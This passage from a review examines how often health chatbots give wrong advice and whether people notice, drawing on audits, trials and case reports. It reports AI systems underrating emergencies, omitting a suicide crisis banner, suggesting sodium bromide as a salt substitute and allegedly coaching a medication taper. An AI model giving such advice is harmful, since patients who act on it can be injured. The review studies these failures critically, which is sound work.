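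This method labeled as critical 13.4% of answers to US licensing exam questions, 9.0% of answers to Indian entrance exam questions, and 2.9% of answers about research abstracts. No physician checked these labels. The instructions for the grading models defined scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "minor concerns," so an answer could be labeled critical for concerns defined as minor. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge this problem. They suspect a false alarm in one of their two worked examples, where an answer was labeled critical mainly because it did not discuss alternative diagnoses.

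The five models also scored answers very differently. Gemma 3's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the group's average, while Qwen2.5-Coder's scores for false information were 60% below it. Ministral was the most lenient overall, perhaps because it was grading its own answers. Using the median limits the effect of one unusual grader, but doesn't correct a mistake that most of the graders share.

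Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a 2026 study by Nasser in which language models' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.042. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the models barely agreed with one another, although each was consistent with itself. By contrast, in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, alpha between pairs of model graders ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. Agreement between models therefore depends on what they are grading and how precisely the instructions define it, so the 0.042 result does not establish a general figure for medical graders.

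Graders can also agree about which answers are worse without agreeing on how many are bad. Gemma 3 was the strictest of the five models in *No-Harm-Jury* and Ministral the most lenient, yet their scores were more closely correlated than those of any other pair. Applying the 0.4 threshold to each model's scores separately would probably have produced very different error rates for the same answers. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, four newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5) all scored simulated counseling sessions higher than an expert panel did on two measures. A model grader is therefore more useful for ranking systems than for estimating how often they are wrong, unless physicians have checked its scores on the same kind of answer.

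### Why the rates differ

Another audit shows how much the error rate depends on the definition of an error. Rachel Draelos and colleagues put 222 questions from patients to four chatbots, including Claude, GPT-4o (2024) and Llama 3 (2024). Claude's answers were problematic in 21.6% of cases and unsafe in 5%, so counting only unsafe answers as errors lowers its rate by about three quarters.

| Study | Questions | Systems | What counts | Rate |
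|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues | 50 prompts designed to draw out misinformation | Five chatbots, February 2025 | Answers that could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 49.6% |
| Draelos and colleagues | 222 questions from patients | Four chatbots, including 2024 models | Unsafe answers | 5% to 13% |
| *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* | 11 questions about a wrist injury | Four chatbots, 2026 | Answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement | 18.2% |
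| Wu and colleagues | 100 consultations and their variants | 24 systems, mostly tested in 2026 | Cases with potential for severe harm, including from omissions | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa | 3,000 exam and research questions | Ministral-14B | Answers that five models scored as harmful | 2.9% to 13.4% |

The table gives 2.9% for two unrelated measures. In NOHARM, it is the best system's rate of potentially severe errors on difficult cases, judged by physicians' standards. In *No-Harm-Jury*, it is the rate at which a small model's answers about research abstracts crossed a threshold that no physician had checked. MedMisBench's attack success rate of 51.5% has yet another denominator, because it covers only questions that a model first answered correctly.

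An average of such rates does not describe any chatbot, or the questions that any group of patients asks. The simple average of 49.6%, from Tiller and colleagues, and 18.2%, from the wrist injury audit, is about 34%. If every answer counts equally, the average is 45%, because Tiller and colleagues graded more answers. A review that pooled dozens of audits would have the same problem, and its narrow margin of error would make the result look more reliable than it is.

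Comparisons within a study are more informative, because the same graders assess every system's answers to the same questions. NOHARM found that some systems make severe errors several times as often as others. This could help a hospital choose between them, even if the true error rates in its clinics differ from those in the study. To measure progress over time, researchers would have to put the same questions to old and new models and have the same graders assess the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

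To estimate how often a chatbot misleads its users, researchers would need a random sample of real health conversations, and physicians would need to list what each answer should contain before reading it. Few researchers have access to such conversations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that nearly half of clinical AI studies still rely on simulated scenarios. Even collections of real questions have gaps. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite an analysis in which questions about suicide and self-harm made up less than 0.7% of health benchmarks. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, so it could draw a sample from its own records, while protecting users' privacy, and let outside physicians grade the answers.

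## What happens when people act on the answers

An error rate counts wrong answers, and most wrong answers injure nobody. Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to the man on warfarin. He will come to harm only if he believes the advice, takes the pills, and nobody, such as a pharmacist or his daughter, stops him in time. The chance of an injury is therefore a product:

$P(\text{injury}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{belief}\mid\text{error}) \times P(\text{action}\mid\text{belief}) \times P(\text{no correction in time}\mid\text{action})$

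The chance of a dangerous error depends partly on how the patient describes his problem, because a chatbot is less likely to suggest ibuprofen if he mentions that he takes warfarin. If a tenth of answers contain a dangerous error, half the people who receive one believe it, half of those act on it, and a fifth of those find out too late, then one conversation in 200 ends in an injury. Halving any of these four probabilities halves the number of injuries, so a pharmacist who catches errors in time can prevent as many injuries as a more accurate model.

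Doctors train for years to get a good description out of a patient, but someone typing to a chatbot has to decide alone what to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

### A trial with and without chatbots

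Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well chatbots help people who have to describe the problem themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person should consider for each scenario.

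The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searched the web) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

The team also gave each model the full text of the scenarios without a participant:

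| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so it succeeded somewhat less than half the time. It chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot groups.

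The chatbots made no detectable difference to what people chose to do next, which usually matters more to their health than whether they can name the disease. In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment." The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for deciding whether to go to the hospital.

Information was lost in two places. Models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Participants then left out about half of what the models had got right. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did little better than they would have by picking at random from the models' suggestions.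 Physicians in the NOHARM study also left out good recommendations.

The team read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never added further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to a passing mention of Saudi Arabia, and another gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

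Two participants given the brain bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is the classic sign of such a bleed, so GPT-4o was right to treat it as important, but it was wrong to reassure the other participant without asking how the headache had started.

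The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its percentages describe old models. Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that OpenAI made this point to NPR and said it had since addressed some of the concerns. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that GPT-5.5 Instant, the free default model in June 2026, performs about as well as OpenAI's best models on the company's own health tests.

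However, the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition almost every time. More medical knowledge would not have closed the gap, though better questions and clearer answers might have. Tests without real people may not detect such an improvement. When Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the patients, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and had difficulty with different scenarios than people did. Only a new trial with real users could show how much current models have improved on this task.

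One participant in the Bean trial justified a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident." But a chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots had to rate their confidence in each answer, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high," including those for all 23 answers that missed an emergency. In the Bean trial, GPT-4o's users did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, yet they were more likely to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

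### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. In February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health had rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 answers. In each answer, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

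The 52% comes from 64 answers about asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health underrated the emergency in 33 of them, 28 of which were about asthma. In a supplementary test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it underrated none of the 128 cases. Combining the two sets gives 33 out of 192, or 17%. Neither figure is a rate for emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses.

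In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but still advised against immediate emergency care. In borderline cases, 13.3% of its answers shifted when friends or family offered reassurance, compared with 3.3% otherwise, though the physicians still considered 30 of the 32 shifted answers acceptable.

A banner with a crisis line number appeared in all 16 answers to one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. Normal laboratory results do not indicate whether someone is at risk of suicide, so omitting the banner is a defect, however one judges the rest of the study.

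OpenAI replied that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations with follow-up questions, that it was available to only a limited number of users, and that work on its safety was continuing, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) raised a similar objection to the exam-like format. They tested it by giving the study's cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varying the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The table shows how many of 12 answers sent the patient to the emergency department, with a range where two grading models disagreed.

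| Emergency | Original prompt, answer by letter | Patient's wording, answer in prose | Patient's wording, answer by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 to 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 to 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share rated too low | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Every prose answer that counted as too low advised the patient to see someone the same day. Many added conditions, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone test came back high. The scale had no level for "today," so the graders recorded these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours." In an earlier experiment by the same team with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers, but in no more than 6 of 25 when they had to reply with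 a letter.

The physician who reviewed the grading for Fraile Navarro and colleagues also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send him there. Most of the 52% depends on who is right about this patient. The replication did not test ChatGPT Health itself or let patients reply to the models' questions, so OpenAI's point about conversations remains untested. Conversation may not always help, because many participants in the Bean trial never supplied the missing details.

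A system can also recognize an emergency and still give the wrong advice, if it puts too much weight on avoiding unnecessary visits. If missing an emergency is $r$ times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a system should send the patient to the emergency department whenever

$P(\text{emergency}) > \dfrac{1}{1+r}$

Whether a patient should be sent to the emergency department depends on the probability of an emergency and on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and about 9% if a missed emergency is ten times worse. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models for this probability separately from their advice. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. Other models, including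 Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients unnecessarily.

ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, which ranked the cases by urgency nearly as well as the other models. When the team told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the failure may have come from not telling the model how to weigh these two errors, which a developer can correct more easily than a lack of medical knowledge. But ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict, so the missing instruction doesn't explain the whole failure. Nobody can now test this explanation, because the version in the study is no longer available. Several of the researchers work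 at Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI.

Newer models still underrate some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk cases too low, Gemini 3.5 Flash underrated 8, and Grok 4.1 underrated 11.

### The bromide case

Missed emergencies harm people by delaying care, but acting on an answer can also cause harm directly. The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT poisoned himself. Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery*, reports that he arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first told the doctors that he took no medications or supplements. His blood tests showed a chloride level of 126, above the normal maximum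 of 108, according to the case report extract in El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025). The reading was misleading because many laboratory machines register bromide as chloride.

The man later told the doctors about the bromide, a former sedative he had bought online and taken for three months, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. He recovered in the hospital.

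His physicians could not check the conversation, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* also notes, so they cannot rule out that ChatGPT gave a warning and he ignored it. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but the physicians may have asked a different question or used a different model. There is good evidence for the last two steps, that he acted on a false belief and that nobody corrected him for three months.

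### What reports of harm can establish

A case report can show that a kind of injury is possible and alert doctors to look for it. A doctor who sees a puzzling chloride level can now ask what the patient has been eating and where the advice came from. But the frequency of such injuries can't be estimated from one case. OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed, there would be about 40 injuries a day. A few published cases are consistent with that rate or with one a thousand times lower.

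Databases of incidents have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) belongs to an entry headed "ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests Sodium Bromide as Chloride Substitute." "Reportedly" is the right word because nobody has a record of the conversation. The entry links five reports about the same man, so counting reports instead of incidents would count him five times. Such databases also overrepresent unusual cases, because a bromide psychosis makes the news, while a man who has a stroke after a chatbot persuades him to stop taking his blood pressure pills looks like any other stroke patient.

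Lawsuits can bring out evidence that doctors lack, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported on October 28 that a family is suing OpenAI over a woman's death, alleging that she came off her epilepsy medicine with ChatGPT's coaching. This is one side's account until a court examines the evidence. If the conversations survive, they could show what the chatbot told her, but the court would still have to decide whether the advice caused her death.

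### Where patients and clinics benefited

The most realistic test of a chatbot that interviews patients took place at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE led the interview and chose questions to elicit missing information. Before suggesting any diagnoses, it summarized what the patient had said and invited corrections. This design addresses the first loss in the Bean trial, because patients did not have to guess which details mattered.

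Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety, but they interjected three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. For the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice matched it in 56%. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about equal to the doctors', but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cheaper.

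The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that patients were healthier as a result. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped for safety, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the study left out pregnant patients and mental health problems. The doctors could read AMIE's list before they examined the patient, so it may have influenced some of the "final" diagnoses. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, told Riddle that he discourages people from using AI to decide whether they have an emergency, but recommends it just before or after an appointment, when a doctor can catch an error in time.

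A model can also help by checking a clinician's work. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians whose software used GPT-4o to flag possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study did not show that patients' health improved, since patients in both groups were about equally likely to say afterward that they felt no better.

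For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no advice. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that these tools give better advice than "your second cousin." The Bean trial does not contradict him, because its control group could use the web and one of the world's better public health sites.

### Who is answerable for a wrong answer

OpenAI's terms place most of the responsibility on the user. After the bromide case, the company referred Live Science to terms stating that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Under its terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, professionals must verify the product's information and use their own judgment, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Terms of service do not bind a court deciding whether a company was negligent, but they affect regulation. Under US federal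 law, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, so a company that disclaims that purpose can usually avoid Food and Drug Administration review before launch. A December 2016 law also exempts some software for clinicians who can check the basis of its advice, but not software for patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health chatbots may need safety evaluations before release, as medical devices do.

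A doctor who follows a model's wrong advice is still responsible for the decision under ordinary malpractice law. Some states have added their own rules. Since January 1, 2025, California has required clinics to label AI-written clinical messages to patients and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Since January 1, 2026, companies that develop or use AI cannot defend themselves in California courts by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff still has to prove that the advice caused the injury, which would have been hard for the man in Seattle without a record of his conversation.

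In the European Union, a 2024 directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and older products remain under rules from 1985. It is unclear how far either set of rules covers bad advice. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled against an Austrian woman who had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours, as a newspaper column advised, when the columnist had meant minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive counts software as a product but not information, so judges will have to decide whether a wrong dose from a chatbot is a software defect or just wrong information.

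## Trust, reliance and whether people notice errors

Trust is a person's belief that a chatbot will give good advice when they can't fully check it. Reliance is whether they follow, check or reject that advice. The two don't always match. A man on warfarin may believe a chatbot's advice to take ibuprofen but not take it because his daughter objects or the pharmacy has closed. He may also doubt the advice and take the pills anyway because his knee hurts.

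Researchers distinguished trust from reliance long before chatbots, in studies of autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They prefer "attitude" to "belief" because trust includes how people feel about what they believe. They argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. A mother whose child has a fever at night may rely on a chatbot she barely trusts because no one else is available. Heavy use of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people trust them.

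A system's trustworthiness is how capable it is at the task, and a person's trust is calibrated when it matches that capability. Too much trust can lead to overreliance, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse in 1997, and too little can lead to disuse, the neglect of a useful system. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

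A person can have well-calibrated trust and still miss every error. Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's answers are right and a user is 90% confident in each of them. Her trust matches the system's reliability, but she cannot tell which tenth of the answers to reject. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. To notice errors, she would need to trust the wrong answers less than the right ones.

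### Measuring trust in a piece of advice

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for people who have just read health advice from an AI system. They rate ten statements from 1 to 5. Five are about trust, such as feeling comfortable following the advice, and five are about distrust, such as thinking it could pose health risks. The short version keeps two of each.

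To test the scale, the team gave each of 385 UK adults one of 27 symptom descriptions. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then read advice from OpenAI's o3 and chose again. Average ratings ranged from 3.5 to 3.8 for the trust statements and from 1.9 to 2.4 for the distrust statements.

Only the 146 participants who initially disagreed with the model could show reliance by switching to its recommendation. Among them, the correlation between trust, as measured by the new scale, and switching was 0.35, so trust accounted for only about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in who switched. Distrust had a weaker correlation, of −0.19. The correlation was 0.24 for an older questionnaire about automated systems in general, but the confidence intervals overlap (0.20 to 0.49 for the new scale and 0.09 to 0.39 for the old one), so the new scale may not be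 a better predictor.

The scale measures trust in one piece of advice, just after someone has read it. A developer could use it to compare two ways of presenting the same answer. It would not show whether a bad answer from one chatbot made someone wary of a different chatbot months later. It also can't show whether the person's trust is deserved. A high score is good if the advice was right, but if the advice was wrong, the person probably missed the error.

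### The argument that errors erode trust

The claim that repeated errors erode trust in health AI depends on five premises:

1. Systems err often enough for users to meet errors.
2. Users notice the errors.
3. The errors that users notice lower their trust.
4. The loss of trust lasts, and spreads from one system to health AI in general.
5. The loss of trust makes care worse.

The error rates in audits and benchmarks make it likely that regular users meet errors. Even if only 5% of answers contained a serious error, and errors occurred independently, someone who asked 20 questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one:

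$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$

It is less clear that users notice errors. Some notice as they read, because the answer conflicts with something they know. Others find out later, when a doctor contradicts the advice or their symptoms get worse. Later discovery is unreliable, since most sore throats heal whatever the advice. A patient who gets worse often can't tell whether the advice or the illness is to blame. The man with bromide poisoning, for example, at first blamed his neighbor. The experiments below test only whether people notice an error when they first see it.

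### What laypeople notice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that doctors had answered on HealthTap, a website where the public can ask doctors questions. Four physicians judged the model's answers, and the team classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a model had written each answer and were right only about half the time.

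In another experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with their answers, imagined being the patient and rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The average trustworthiness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.26 for the model's high-accuracy answers, 4.06 for its low-accuracy answers and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Participants were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors'.

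This study supports a weaker claim than Kopka and colleagues make when they cite it as finding that patients often trust AI over clinicians even when the AI is demonstrably wrong. The participants were not patients. An answer could also count as low accuracy if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe," so some low-accuracy answers may have contained no definite error. The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. In a follow-up test, physicians who knew the source rated the model's answers below the doctors', while other physicians who didn't know rated the two about equally. Some of the "low accuracy" labels may therefore reflect a bias against AI.

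The doctors' answers were also harder to read. Participants rated their understanding of them at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for the model's low-accuracy answers, and one doctor's advice on taping fingers was full of typing errors. Participants may simply have trusted the clearer answers. Comparing the model's high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers is more informative, because participants understood both about equally well. Physicians found a large difference in accuracy between these two groups, but participants' trust differed by only 0.2 points.

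People were better at noticing cruder errors. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports an August 2025 study in which 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, saw 15 short chatbot exchanges. The exchanges included two accurate answers and one inaccurate answer on each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. When the advice was inaccurate, participants disagreed that it was accurate 58% of the time, agreed 23% of the time and were otherwise neutral. They also disputed the accurate answers 14% of the time.

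In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the share of participants who accepted an inaccurate answer ranged from 11.3% for heartburn to 35.7% for headache. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous," while the headache answer suggested eye strain or dehydration. Only 42% of participants disputed the false reassurance about chest pain, compared with 77% for heartburn. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' proposal that false reassurance is easier to detect when people know a condition is dangerous, as with chest pain.

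The wording of the answers may be a better explanation. Participants disputed the two tentative inaccurate answers, about chest pain and the headache, less often than the three confident ones. It is easier to object to a flat statement that heartburn is never dangerous than to a suggestion that a headache is "probably just eye strain." Five answers are too few to confirm this, but if it is true, errors could be harder to notice when a model hedges them than when it states them confidently.

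Disclaimers did little to change whether participants would seek a second opinion. The share who would ranged from 50.4% to 88.7% among answers with a disclaimer, and was highest for the crude answer about heartburn. Two inaccurate answers without a disclaimer also reached about 88%, so participants seem to have responded more to the advice than to the warning.

The 58% detection rate probably overstates how often people notice errors in everyday use. The survey asked on every page whether the advice was accurate, which would make people more suspicious, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, so participants may have improved as they went along. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without having a clinician check.

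### Community health workers in Rajasthan

People with some medical training might be expected to notice more errors. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested 61 ASHAs, community health workers who connect rural households in India with the public health system. The women had done the job for almost 15 years on average, but none had used a chatbot based on a language model. In August 2024, each looked at four scripted WhatsApp exchanges between a health worker and a chatbot, in which about half the chatbot's answers were wrong, and said whether she would follow its advice.

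The workers followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones on questions that their training clearly answered, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. They followed 61.7% of the incorrect answers on questions whose answers were harder to apply in practice, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth.

Health workers followed the chatbot's wrong answers far more often when it told stories about fellow workers, such as "Radhika, an ASHA in your area," than when it cited health department guidelines. On the clear-cut questions, they followed 18 of 20 wrong answers (90%) from the version that told stories and 1 of 11 (9.1%) from the version that cited guidelines. These numbers are small, but the harder questions showed the same pattern (16 of 16 and 1 of 14).

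In MedMisBench, by contrast, language models accepted false claims far more readily from an authority than from a patient. The health workers said that the official tone reminded them of their training and made them stop and compare. They may also have found the department's supposed guidelines easier to check because they had learned the real ones, whereas they had no way to check what a colleague in another village had done.

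Workers preferred the colleague's voice in 53 of 61 comparisons and the department's voice in 11 of 61. A developer who chose the design users liked best would pick the one whose errors users were least likely to reject.

People sometimes follow wrong advice even when they notice that it conflicts with what they know. One worker was confused by a chatbot's false rule that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of the rule, but she agreed with it because a colleague had supposedly given the same advice and she thought it might be a new update. The workers could answer only yes or no, whereas in the field she might have called a supervisor.

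The table compares how often people accepted right and wrong answers. For Shekar and colleagues, "right" and "wrong" mean high and low accuracy.

| Study | Measure of acceptance | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Agreed that the advice was accurate | 75% | 23% |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, clear-cut questions | Would follow the advice | 84.7% | 58.7% |
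| Wadhwa and colleagues, harder questions | Would follow the advice | 85.5% | 61.7% |

Acceptance of right answers varies by 20 percentage points between studies, and acceptance of wrong answers varies by 64 points. Some of this variation arises because the studies used different measures: only Denecke and Gabarron let people give a neutral answer about accuracy. Much of the rest probably comes from the errors, which ranged from doubtful advice to obvious nonsense, so no single detection rate could describe them all.

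Wadhwa and colleagues define "calibrated trust" as the rate at which workers followed right answers minus the rate at which they followed wrong ones. This is closer to what Lee and See call resolution, because it measures whether people can tell good advice from bad. The difference was 26 points on the clear-cut questions. It was 81 points for the chatbot with the department's voice and −15 points for the one with the colleague's voice, so workers followed the second chatbot's wrong answers more often than its right ones.

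### Physicians who follow wrong advice

Physicians know enough to recognize many errors, but they may not look for them. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it closely enough to catch an error. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that it overlaps with complacency and that attention is central to both. A doctor can know that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together and still approve a plan that contains both if she reads it while thinking about the next patient.

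In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

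Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the second group's cases had no error in them. If both groups did equally well on those cases, and the six cases were equally difficult, the second group's first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with errors:

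$2\times 76.1\%-90.5\%=61.7\%$

So the physicians probably still got most of the flawed cases right. Some may have spotted the errors, but others may never have seen them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The scores don't measure how many physicians read an error and recognized it.

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have objected that wrong information from any source would lower physicians' scores. This is a good objection to calling the result automation bias. To show that physicians defer to machines in particular, the trial would have needed a group that received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone or only missed out on the help that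 the others received.

The objection matters less for whether people notice errors. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis has no reason to trust its source less, whether that source is a chatbot or a colleague.

An older experiment with radiologists suggests that experience only partly protects against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was fictitious and was not presented as a chatbot, so the experiment measured deference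 to supposed AI advice on images. Real products may also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

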